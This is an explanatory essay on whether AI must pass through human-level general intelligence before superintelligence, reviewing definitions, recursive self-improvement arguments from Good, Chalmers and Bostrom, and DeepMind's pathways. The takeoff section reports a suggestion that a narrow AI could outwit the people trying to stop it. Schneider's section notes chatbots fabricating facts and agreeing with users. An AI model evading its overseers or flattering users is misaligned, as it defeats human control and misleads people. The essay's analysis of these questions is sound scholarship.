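# Must AI Reach General Intelligence Before Superintelligence? The Argument and Its Weak Points

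## What is meant by AGI, superintelligence and a necessary step

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is at least as capable as a typical human on nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Writers on the future of AI usually describe a sequence that begins with narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and continues to AGI and then superintelligence. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, presents this sequence in a table. The table runs from chess programs and image-recognition software, through increasingly competent general-purpose systems, to a superintelligence that outperforms the collective expertise of humans.

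People often assume, without arguing for it, that AGI will come before superintelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of 170 researchers from 2012 and 2013. The poll asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and then how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years or thirty years "thereafter". It had no answer option for respondents who expected the far superior machines to arrive without merely human-level ones first.

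Forecasters care whether AGI comes before superintelligence because, if it does, governments and developers will have some warning. They could study a machine of roughly human ability, try their safety methods on it and argue about it before anyone had to deal with something far more capable. Some plans already depend on this order. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds that on many assumptions the best course is to move quickly to AGI capability and then pause before full deployment. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, a magazine summary, puts the useful delay at months or single-digit years in most cases. Such a plan depends on someone noticing that AGI has arrived, because the pause would start late if the first system anyone noticed was already superintelligent.

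### Where the bars sit

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a widely used definition of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Müller and Bostrom quote it, the word covers any mind that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom has also used a looser definition, which the computer scientist Yorick Wilks quotes in a Gresham College lecture (Wilks 2019). It requires the intellect only to outperform the best human minds across "many very general cognitive domains". Wilks explains that the definitions need a clause about domains because computers have long beaten people at arithmetic, and later at chess, yet nobody wants to call a pocket calculator superintelligent.

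Google DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaFold are modern examples of narrow superhuman systems. Like the calculator, each beats humans in one domain but cannot work outside it. AlphaGo plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists. Neither can write a letter or plan a journey. AlphaFold would come no closer to meeting the "virtually all domains" clause however much its predictions improved.

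Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) turned this distinction into a grid in *Position*, the paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI". They rate a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does at that level). The examples below are theirs, and the last column shows their judgments at the time.

| Level | Performance needed | Narrow examples | General examples |
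|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | crowd workers behind a computer interface |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT and its rivals of 2023 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none yet |
| 4, Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
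| 5, Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none yet (this cell is ASI) |

Two details of the grid matter for the question of order. A general system's level depends on its minimum performance over most tasks, so a Level 2 system may well be Level 5 at some of them. The percentiles also compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A machine that performed at the median of skilled adults in translation, programming, law and accountancy would already have a range that few people, if any, can match. So "Competent AGI", the cell that Morris and colleagues think best fits most older uses of the word AGI, is considerably more capable than an average person.

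A weakness of the grid is that it has only two grades of breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised this. Their own scheme, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has five levels of generality. Morris and colleagues also decline to say what share of tasks a system must master to count as general, though they expect it to be very high but short of 100%.

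The most detailed recent attempt to describe the gap between AGI and superintelligence also comes from Google DeepMind. In *From AGI to ASI*, which appeared in June 2026 and has since been revised, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the Competent level for AGI, roughly the median human on most cognitive tasks. Their bar for ASI is far higher than the top cell of the grid. An ASI must exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, and they explicitly rule out AlphaGo and AlphaFold. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform them and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. The technology is limited to that of 2010 because people get more capable as their tools improve, and without a cut-off the experts could build a superintelligence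 and use it to solve the problem.

Other authors set different thresholds. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and divides intelligence into ten cognitive domains. On tests adapted from human psychology, it gives GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a standard that Morris and colleagues place at Level 4. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system that matches or exceeds the top human expert in essentially everything. The table of definitions in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes an even stricter one, which requires AI to outperform the smartest humans at all cognitive skills.

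Morris and colleagues would call a machine slightly better than the best living human at nearly every cognitive task a superintelligence, Aguirre would call it AGI, and Genewein and colleagues would place it somewhere between the two. A forecast that "AGI will come five years before ASI" can therefore be right under one pair of definitions and wrong under another, even if everyone agrees on which machines exist in which year. Setting the two thresholds far apart makes it easier to defend the claim that some time must pass between them, but it also means that the machines built during that time would be ones that no individual human can match.

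There is also no agreed way to tell when a system has reached a given threshold. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which treats the Levels of AGI as a first step, finds that existing tests do not cover the full range of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

### The Legg-Hutter score

The definitions so far compare AI with people. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later helped write the 2026 DeepMind report, proposed a measure that does not. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts by informally defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with new observations and a reward, which is a number indicating how well the agent is doing. In their example, a player guesses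 how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guesses are the actions, the sight of the coins is the observation, and the money won is the reward.

To get a single number for an agent $\pi$, they add up how well it does in every environment $\mu$ that a computer could in principle simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $E$ is the set of all such environments. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$; Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which the total never exceeds 1. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simpler environments more weight, since each extra bit halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight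 of about one in a million.

Legg and Hutter apply this measure to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's expected reward is very high in the chess environment, but the rules of chess take many bits to write down, so chess has a tiny weight in the score. Deep Blue does badly in every other environment, so its total score is very low. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought the most reward after each observation, and picks at random one time in ten, scores higher because it can learn some regularity in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter also note that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers intervened. AlphaGo and AlphaFold would score about as poorly as Deep Blue, for the same reason.

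Legg and Hutter concede that no program can compute $K$ exactly, which is a serious defect in a practical test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to approximate the score and found that building a usable test is not straightforward. The weights are also disputed. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the maxim of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects that justification. The objection has some force, since the tasks people care about are not obviously the ones with short programs.

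Genewein and colleagues use the score loosely, to support the idea of a continuum on which ASI sits well above AGI. At the far end is AIXI, a theoretical agent that attains the highest possible score but that no computer can run. An agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones, so generality is part of what a high score means. But the formula rates an agent without regard to how it was built or what its builders had made before, so it doesn't show whether AGI must come first.

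### Three claims in one sentence

"AI must reach general intelligence before superintelligence" can express three different claims, so the claims are easy to confuse.

On the definitional reading, anything superintelligent is by definition also generally intelligent. This reading would be wrong if a system clearly deserved to be called superintelligent but fell short of typical humans in a good share of cognitive domains.

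On the passage reading, AI development must go through an AGI stage, a noticeable period in which the best systems are AGI but not yet superintelligent. This reading would be refuted if development jumped, with no noticeable interval, from systems that still had serious gaps below human level to a superintelligence.

On the causal reading, people can build superintelligence only with the help of AGI or by extending it. Building a superintelligence with specialised tools alone, without extending any AGI, would disprove this.

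The definitional reading is the easiest of these to establish. If AGI means at least typical human level on nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means far above human level on virtually all of them, then every superintelligence is an AGI, because anything far above a level is at least at that level. This follows from the definitions, so no experiment could show otherwise. Likewise, in the grid of Morris and colleagues, a system that outperforms everyone on most tasks has also passed the 50th percentile on those tasks.

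However, the proof doesn't establish an order in time. A plank cut to three metres is longer than one metre but was never a one-metre plank, whereas a child who grows to 1.8 metres was once 1.2 metres tall. Whether AI development resembles the plank or the child depends on how people build AI. The definitions hold in both cases, so we can't use them to predict whether an AGI stage will occur or how long it would last.

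Even this modest truth depends on the wording. It holds only if AGI means "at least human level". If AGI means *roughly* human level, as in the DeepMind report's phrase "roughly as intelligent as a single human", then a superintelligence is too capable to be an AGI in that sense. The mismatch is even clearer under the philosopher Susan Schneider's strict definition, by which an observer could not tell an AGI from a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. The proof also requires that superintelligence be defined over "virtually all domains". On Bostrom's looser wording, a machine could qualify as superintelligent if it were superb in many general domains but poor in several others, much like what Schneider calls a savant system.

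*Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary from an online reading group, describes a harder case from Bostrom's own book. A *quality* superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, but it is not necessarily better or faster at the things humans can do. Such a mind might therefore lack human-level general competence. One can fairly object that it fails Bostrom's main definition and should not be called a superintelligence, but that objection is only about the word. Such a mind could still arrive without AGI coming first as a warning.

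The passage reading depends heavily on the phrase "long enough to notice". Suppose that a single training run took a model from well below human level to far above it. An intermediate version might match a typical human, perhaps for an afternoon, and perhaps nobody would test it. That would satisfy a claim about continuity, but it would be no use to forecasters. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related point in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that there was no exact day on which chess programs became human-level, but that by the time the programs could crush the world champion, that day had passed.

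AI systems are better at some skills than others, which adds to the difficulty. Another post from the reading group, *Superintelligence Reading Group*, observes that a machine at least as good as a human at every mental skill would in practice be much better at many of them, and so might look "very super-human" from the start. Genewein and colleagues also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. An AGI might therefore not look like a machine that is about as clever as a person. The AGI stage could still be long if progress from "superhuman at many things" to "far beyond large groups of experts at virtually everything" is slow.

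The causal reading usually rests on recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI improves AI research and so yields better AI. In Müller and Bostrom's classic version, if people could create general ability at a roughly human level, this creation could in turn create yet higher intelligence, and so on. This is one way AGI might lead to superintelligence, but the causal reading needs the stronger claim that superintelligence can't be reached any other way. *From AGI to ASI* could be misused in the same way. It describes four routes (scaling up, new algorithms, large groups of AI agents, and recursive improvement), and all four start from AGI because the paper's subject is the path from AGI to superintelligence.

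Either the passage reading or the causal reading can also be true without the other. An AGI might design its successor within a week, inside one company, before outsiders knew the AGI existed. Superintelligence would then have depended on AGI, but the world would have had no warning. Or AGI might be in ordinary use for ten years while a separate team, without its help, built a superintelligence on quite different principles. The world would then have had timely warning, even though AGI had contributed nothing to the superintelligence.

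## The argument that general intelligence must come first

The usual argument that AGI must come before superintelligence grew out of an idea more than sixty years old, that a machine good at designing machines could design its own successor. This idea gives some reason to think that AGI would be enough to bring about superintelligence, but it doesn't show that AGI is required. The argument needs a further claim to show that, either about the abilities that research requires or about what general intelligence is.

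### Good's machine that designs machines

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966, usually cited as 1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) quotes the passage in *The Singularity* and spells out the reasoning. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so the ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any human. If humans designed this machine, then the machine, as a better designer, could design a successor more intelligent than itself. The successor could do the same, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

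By most definitions, a machine that outdoes everyone at everything is already superintelligent. Good was therefore describing what would happen after the first superintelligence, and his argument leaves open what has to come before it. His argument also relies on only one of the machine's abilities, designing machines. A machine that surpassed humans at this but was bad at poetry and diplomacy would start the same sequence, as long as its successors kept the ability. Good came closer to saying this in an earlier version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), where he spoke only of a machine "good enough" to work on designing a better one.

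Good (1962) also described a path that does pass through human level. Evolution had spent only a million years on creatures in human form, so he suggested that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, people could probably then build the equivalent of a baby, and for a small percentage more they could reach "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, explain its own construction to it and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. This partly fits the passage reading, since development does go through human level. But if going from an ordinary baby to a Newton costs so little extra, people would have little time to notice the stage in between.

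### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers distinguishes three grades of machine. What he calls AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, which makes it close to AGI. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
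2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, shortages, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. One of his reasons for the first premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without forethought, so people, who can plan ahead, should manage it much faster.

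The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. Human reproduction is not obviously extendible because, as he points out, better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a brain on a computer, is not obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Chalmers argues that AI will either come from an extendible method or soon lead to one.

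This is a reason to expect any AGI stage to end. It is also some reason to doubt that such a stage will happen, though Chalmers doesn't draw that conclusion. A developer with an extendible method has no particular reason to stop at human level, and a large enough first attempt might overshoot it.

For the third premise he formalises Good's reasoning. Suppose that each generation of machine can design a successor that is better by a factor of at least $\delta$. If $G_0$ is the ability of the original designers, the $n$-th generation has an ability of at least

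$$G_n \geq \delta^{\,n} G_0$$

With gains of 10% per generation ($\delta = 1.1$), a hundredfold improvement takes 49 generations. The argument depends on $\delta$ not shrinking, an assumption that Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. He considers a case where it fails, in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. The total improvement would then be only about 21%, however many generations there were. He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to the argument, but still finds the thesis fairly plausible.

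Chalmers uses human-level AI as a first step, but his argument does not need it. He begins with a shorter version, in which there will be AI+, and if there is AI+, there will be AI++. He then adds the premise that there will be AI, to make the arrival of AI+ easier to believe. Because he defines AI as human level *or greater*, that premise would be true even if the first success were already AI+, with no AGI stage before it. His chain of generations also starts with the first AI+ and its creator, who may be human.

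He also names routes that avoid the step. People might enhance human brains with implants until those brains outperformed any unaided person's, and he counts such brains as artificial. More importantly for the causal reading, he writes that the recursive path "need not start at the human level". A system far below human level overall would be enough if it could improve itself or design better successors. He adds that humans are the clearest example of a system that can do this, and that it isn't obvious that any less intelligent system can.

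Chalmers also restates the argument without the notion of intelligence, because he knows many researchers reject the idea that intelligence is a single measurable quantity. He needs only an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming. If people can write a program that programs better than they do, that program can write a still better one, and programming ability keeps increasing. Whether scientific reasoning or the ability to make peace also improves depends on how closely those abilities correlate with programming ability, which Chalmers considers an open question. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) discusses this part of Chalmers's paper in *Superintelligence*, a review essay that shares its main title with Bostrom's book. He thinks Chalmers shows very clearly that the argument still works if intelligence is a mix of different abilities, as long as technology can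 keep improving some of the key ones.

The link between abilities can also be indirect. A superb programmer might be poor at science and still build a system that is good at it. This is a difficulty for the causal reading, because the designer would lack general intelligence while its product had it. Evolution, a process without any intelligence, did something like this when it produced human minds. But it took a very long time, and Chalmers counts it as at most an indirect example of a system creating a more intelligent one.

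### Bostrom's baseline and crossover

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks how long it would take to get from a human-level general machine to a radically superintelligent one. He marks several points along the way. The first is the human baseline, where a machine matches human ability. Next comes the crossover, beyond which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. The system then matches the whole of human civilisation, and finally reaches what he calls strong superintelligence.

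*Timing and takeoff (75-80)*, a set of reading notes on the book, records the relation that governs the speed:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the amount of work that programmers and the system itself put into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Doubling the work doubles the speed of improvement if recalcitrance stays the same, but leaves the speed unchanged if recalcitrance also doubles. Past the crossover, each improvement in the AI adds to the work available for the next one. The transition may be slow, moderate or fast, depending on how recalcitrance changes. Goertzel reports that Bostrom expects it to take years rather than decades. Goertzel agrees, and thinks it will take well under the sixteen years between the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predicted dates for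 human-level AI (2029) and a technological singularity (2045).

These ideas matter mainly to the passage reading because they bear on whether the AGI stage would last long enough to notice, but they don't establish that the stage will occur. Bostrom's question starts with a machine already at the human baseline and concerns the time after that. His formula also doesn't require the crossover to be above that baseline. The crossover depends on who does the improving, so a system that was weak at many human tasks but very productive at AI research could reach it before reaching the human baseline.

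In the online reading group discussion *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, one participant went further and suggested that a takeoff might involve no general intelligence. An AI would only have to be extremely good in one area critical to civilisation, such as warfare or financial trading, and able to outwit the people who tried to stop it. That could be a catastrophe, but it wouldn't disprove the claim that general intelligence must come before superintelligence, because a system that wins wars and does little else is powerful but not superintelligent. The ability to outwit determined opponents also sounds much broader than skill at trading.

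### Enough and required

Good, Chalmers and Bostrom all argue that once a machine reaches a certain ability, a better one will follow. If they are right, AGI is *sufficient* for superintelligence, at least when nothing interferes. But this doesn't show that AGI is *necessary*, because their arguments don't rule out reaching superintelligence without it.

Defenders and critics of the intelligence explosion can both describe it without assuming that a program must match humans across the board before it starts improving itself. Muehlhauser (2012), defending the idea, writes that it would require only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms humans. Thorstad (2024), a critic, says that the hypothesis begins with artificial agents gaining the ability to improve their own intelligence.

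The forward argument can still support a prediction. If AGI is likely to arrive soon and to lead quickly to superintelligence, it may well do so before any other route succeeds. But that prediction depends on how quickly the other routes progress, so better evidence about them could change it. Anyone who thinks that AGI *must* come first has to rule out the other routes.

### Research as a task for generalists

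One way to rule them out is to argue that only a general system could do the research that leads to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues assume something similar when they discuss how to test very advanced AI. Among other things, they suggest setting open-ended goals, such as general scientific progress, on the grounds that a system needs general intelligence to make progress on them.

They don't defend the assumption, but it isn't hard to defend. Someone running a research project has to choose a question worth asking, find out what others have tried, write code or build apparatus, notice when a result looks odd, and work out whether it is a mistake or a discovery. Failure at any one of these can stop the project, so great strength in one ability doesn't make up for the lack of another. Nobody can list in advance the abilities the next problem will require. A specialised system has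 a fixed set of abilities, and sooner or later the research will need one it lacks.

This argument is good for AI that does research alone, but much weaker when people remain involved, because they can supply whatever abilities the AI lacks. A laboratory with fifty human scientists and an AI that is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others has all the abilities on the list, even though the AI is not AGI. The list also covers less than "nearly all cognitive tasks". AI research doesn't obviously require following a film plot or telling when a friend is upset, and a system could have every ability that research does require while performing worse than typical humans at other tasks.

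Work by existing systems partly supports this. Genewein and colleagues, who describe current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough", list faster algorithms for multiplying matrices, optimised chip circuits now in production, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. They also say that current systems already speed up AI research to some degree, for instance by making coding faster. These tasks are mostly well-defined, often with answers that can be checked automatically. Systems short of AGI can therefore do valuable pieces of research, but it remains uncertain whether they could do all of it.

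One hypothesis, which Genewein's co-author Alexander Lerchner calls the abstraction barrier, might explain why they couldn't. Today's models learn mainly from human writing. Under this hypothesis, they can recombine the concepts in that writing but cannot form fundamentally new ones. In the DeepMind team's thought experiment, developers train a modern model on as much text as usual, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. The team think it highly improbable that such a model would reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus.

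If the barrier is real, research that leads to superintelligence may need an ability that current systems lack. That ability is not the same as AGI, because AGI only has to match a typical human, and a typical human would not have got from pre-Newtonian science to general relativity either. The research argument seems to require a system that is better than AGI at inventing concepts but could be worse in several other respects.

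### General intelligence as a single mechanism

A second way to rule out the rivals comes from Thane Ruthenis's online essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. Ruthenis argues that general intelligence is one mechanism, which a system either has or lacks, and that a system without it will not produce transformative research however skilled it becomes.

Ruthenis compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness. A computing system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. A system that falls just short of the requirement can't do this, however large it is, but the requirement is easy to meet. On this view, humans are universal in a similar way because they can always form a new abstraction. They can treat a long run of chess moves as a strategy, or a mass of traders as a market, and reason about the strategy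 or market directly. Memory limits what they can hold in mind, but Ruthenis regards that as a difference of quantity, and pen and paper help. Any agent in a world too big to fit inside its own mind will need the same ability, because it can't know in advance what it will have to understand.

Ruthenis thinks that large language models, which learn to predict text, lack the mechanism. If someone makes up a variable name, tells a model that its value is −1 and asks for the sum of 3 and the variable, the model will answer 2. Ruthenis suggests that the model has a ready-made procedure for sums with a slot for a variable's name, and that more abstract procedures of the same kind account for everything else it does. Training builds the procedures, and the finished model can fill in the slots but can't add new ones.

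If all this is right, the causal reading has strong support. A superintelligence has to cope with whatever it meets, so it must contain the mechanism. Once a system has the mechanism, developers can strengthen it with more computing power, and the system can learn to use it more often and more skilfully. The human brain is not a natural limit on these improvements.

The same account weakens the passage reading. Ruthenis uses "AGI" to mean any system that has the mechanism, however feebly, rather than one that performs at a human level. In a weak AGI, the mechanism would have few resources and older habits would usually override it, so the system would behave much like its predecessors and observers might miss it. Alternatively, since current models are already very capable without the mechanism, the first model to acquire it might become strongly superintelligent within a few steps of a single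 training run. Ruthenis also allows for slower growth, since humans with modern brains lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years before they built civilisations. Still, although this argument does the most to make general intelligence necessary, it also makes general intelligence least likely to give a useful warning.

The comparison with computers shows that some abilities are all-or-nothing, but not whether general intelligence is one of them. Turing-completeness is also a poor guide to what a machine will accomplish. Leaving memory aside, a hobbyist's toy computer and a supercomputer are both Turing-complete. They differ in practice in speed, storage and software, all of which come in degrees. General intelligence might likewise have a threshold that exists in theory but explains little about what systems can do.

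The claim is hard to test because, as Ruthenis concedes, an outside observer can hardly tell whether a system short of superintelligence has the mechanism. Still, the mathematical and engineering results of current systems count somewhat against it. If those systems have the mechanism, a general system can remain well short of superintelligence for some time. If they don't, systems without it can contribute more to research than Ruthenis expected. One could reply that the results only recombine known ideas, as Lerchner's hypothesis would predict, and that the research that matters is of another kind. That may be true, but it narrows Ruthenis's original claim.

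### Whether DeepMind's four pathways need AGI

The four pathways Genewein and colleagues describe can run in parallel and reinforce one another. The question for each is whether anything prevents it from starting below AGI.

Scaling means using larger models, more data and more computing power. Developers used it to get from much weaker systems to today's, so the method doesn't require AGI. The DeepMind team doubt that scaling up today's basic training method will be enough to reach AGI or ASI, but starting from AGI would not remove any such limit. Running millions or billions of very fast copies of an AGI is a form of scaling that does require AGI, and the team find it hard to deny that this would amount to ASI, even if each copy stayed at human level. AGI might also help supply training data, since high-quality human text may run out later this decade and models can degrade if developers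 naively train them on their own output. However, the team also describe ways existing models might produce useful data, such as using extra computing power to improve their answers before other models learn from them.

An algorithmic paradigm shift, meaning a change as large as a new architecture or training procedure, is the pathway that depends least on AGI. Human researchers introduced the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, without AGI, and they could make the next such change too. No one can predict how capable the resulting systems would be, so a new paradigm might take AI from below human level to far above it. Genewein and colleagues themselves say that systems less capable than AGI may help speed up the research that leads to it.

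In the third pathway, many AI agents form groups and divide up the work. The DeepMind team describe the members as AGIs and compare the groups to companies and research institutes, whose members are people. They also mention that such groups could grow out of a market in AI services and tools. A single service in such a market doesn't have to be general. Whether a group of narrower systems could be superintelligent depends on how much generality the organisation can supply when its members lack it.

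The DeepMind team say that weak forms of the last pathway, recursive improvement, already exist, including automated searches for better network designs and AI-assisted chip design. They also cite AlphaZero, which played against itself and learned from the results until it was superhuman at chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero shows that a system can improve itself a great deal without general intelligence, but it improved only its play at those games.

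AGI would make the most difference by replacing human researchers. The DeepMind team cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement in computer chips, now takes about eighteen times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many more people takes years. If AI systems could do the work, a company could start about twenty times as many copies within hours by taking computing power from other jobs, or within weeks by installing new hardware. The company would still have to wait for experiments and chip factories, which the team expect to slow the loop. The comparison also holds only if the copies do research as well as human researchers, which a system might manage while still being worse than typical humans at many other things.

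## Whether intelligence forms one scale with a human level on it

An AI that does research as well as people do, but is worse than a typical person at much else, has no obvious place in the sequence from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence. The passage reading relies on that sequence, since on this reading development must go through a human-level stage. That makes sense only if "human level" is a point that every path to superintelligence has to pass. Several philosophers and AI researchers doubt this, for different reasons.

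### Chatbots as savant systems

Schneider (2026), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, contrasts AGI with her own notion of a savant system. She criticizes what she calls the Standard View, that AI will reach superintelligence by first reaching AGI and then improving itself. She thinks people who hold this view usually have strict AGI in mind, a machine whose cognitive abilities are indistinguishable from a normal human's. In a weaker sense, dogs and octopuses also have general intelligence, because they combine information from different senses and subjects and respond flexibly to new situations.

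Schneider argues that general AI already exists in the weaker sense. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini work with text, images and speech and can move between subjects. But they make up facts more than normal adults do, and they tend more to agree with whatever the user already believes. They can also write a ten-page paper in seconds, which no adult can do. A savant system has this mix of serious deficits and extreme abilities.

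Schneider's argument relies on the chatbots' extreme abilities. Better engineering might remove their deficits, but they would still write and recall far faster than any person. To become a strict AGI, a chatbot would have to be "dumbed down" in those abilities, and she can't see why developers would do that just to satisfy a definition. AI could therefore go from today's savant systems to superintelligence without anyone building a machine that performs like a normal person. She finished the paper in January 2025 and her examples are chatbots of that period, but the argument doesn't depend on any particular deficit lasting.

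This seems right, and it refutes the passage reading if AGI means strict AGI. It is a much weaker objection if AGI means *at least* human level, because an AGI can then be superhuman to any degree and nobody has to dumb it down. Schneider describes a superintelligence as outsmarting humans in every way possible, so a savant system can't become one while it still has its deficits. Once developers have fixed the last deficit, the system is at least at human level in every area. It might already be far beyond human level in all of them, in which case there was no prior AGI stage, but showing that takes more than the point about dumbing down. Schneider also leaves open whether AI will ever get that far, suggesting that it might remain poor at reasoning about consciousness, emotions or morality.

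Her practical warning holds under either definition. A humanlike machine may never be built, so people who wait for one as the sign that superintelligence is near may never see that sign.

### Many abilities and no agreed weights

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) agree with Schneider and go further. They reject the "linear model", the assumption that one can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. Many people who predict an intelligence explosion make this assumption, since a graph of intelligence rising over time needs a single quantity on its vertical axis.

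Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The number of possible goals and environments is enormous, and a being can do well with some and badly with others. Reducing this to one number requires dividing cognition into types of task, deciding how much each type counts and picking a formula for combining the results. They think every such choice is arbitrary. If Model X puts a system's intelligence at 3.56, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer.

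Even if we know everything about a system's performance, whether it has passed human level overall can depend on how we combine its scores. Suppose we score three abilities so that a typical human gets 100 in each, and a system gets 200 in mathematics, 200 in software and 20 in managing a firm. The plain average is 140, which is above human level. But if managing a firm counts for 60% and the other two for 20% each, the same system gets 92, which is below it. Multiplying the three scores and taking the cube root, which penalises weak spots, gives 93, even though all three abilities count equally.

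The linear model would be more plausible if a single capacity lay behind all these abilities. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the statistical factor behind this *g*. Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* includes a comment in which Pinker, a psychologist, defends *g* as a measure of differences between people but denies that we can learn anything about AI from it. He compares it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a powerful engine may also have a good sound system, but nobody can design a "supervehicle" by extrapolating the rating. If superintelligence just meant a very high IQ score, he adds, we would have had it since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any human.

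Aaronson, a computer scientist, replies that someone in the nineteenth century could have made the same complaint about the computer. They could have asked why anyone would imagine one device that plays music, keeps a calendar, sends messages and does difficult calculations, as if a single power lay behind them all. That device now exists, so this is a good reply to anyone who thinks one machine can't have many unrelated abilities. It doesn't help the linear model much, though, because computers didn't acquire these abilities together. They were doing difficult calculations decades before they were any use for playing music.

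Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that even a single scale of intelligence would give us no reason to expect a humanlike machine. A system that went from below human intelligence to above it would have to match humans overall at some point, but it might do so with some abilities far beyond ours and others far below. They compare this to climbing a mountain, where every hiker who reaches the summit passes the three-quarter mark, but not all by the same path. They themselves think the mountain has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a related point when she listed the idea that a chess computer's intelligence is continuous with a human's as a common fallacy about AI.

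Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain what they call strange intelligence, with a pattern of strengths and weaknesses unlike ours. They also expect humans to stay ahead at some things as long as human and machine minds have different architectures. They therefore think a very capable savant is much more likely than a system that beats us at virtually everything.

However, if one system is better than another at every ability on a list, it ranks higher whatever weight each ability gets. Similarly, a system meets the definitions of AGI or superintelligence used here if it reaches the threshold in nearly every domain, so its scores don't have to be added up. I think this is enough to answer the objection about weights to the passage reading.

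It still needs a list of domains, and the list is open to the same objection. Suppose a system reaches human level in nine domains out of ten and fails at social understanding. That's 90%, which might count as "nearly all". If someone else splits social understanding into five narrower domains and the system fails at all of them, it has passed nine out of fourteen, or 64%. A system with no gaps avoids this problem, since it passes however we divide up the domains. But the problem could make the date of AGI unclear, because a system close to becoming an AGI is likely to have a few deep gaps.

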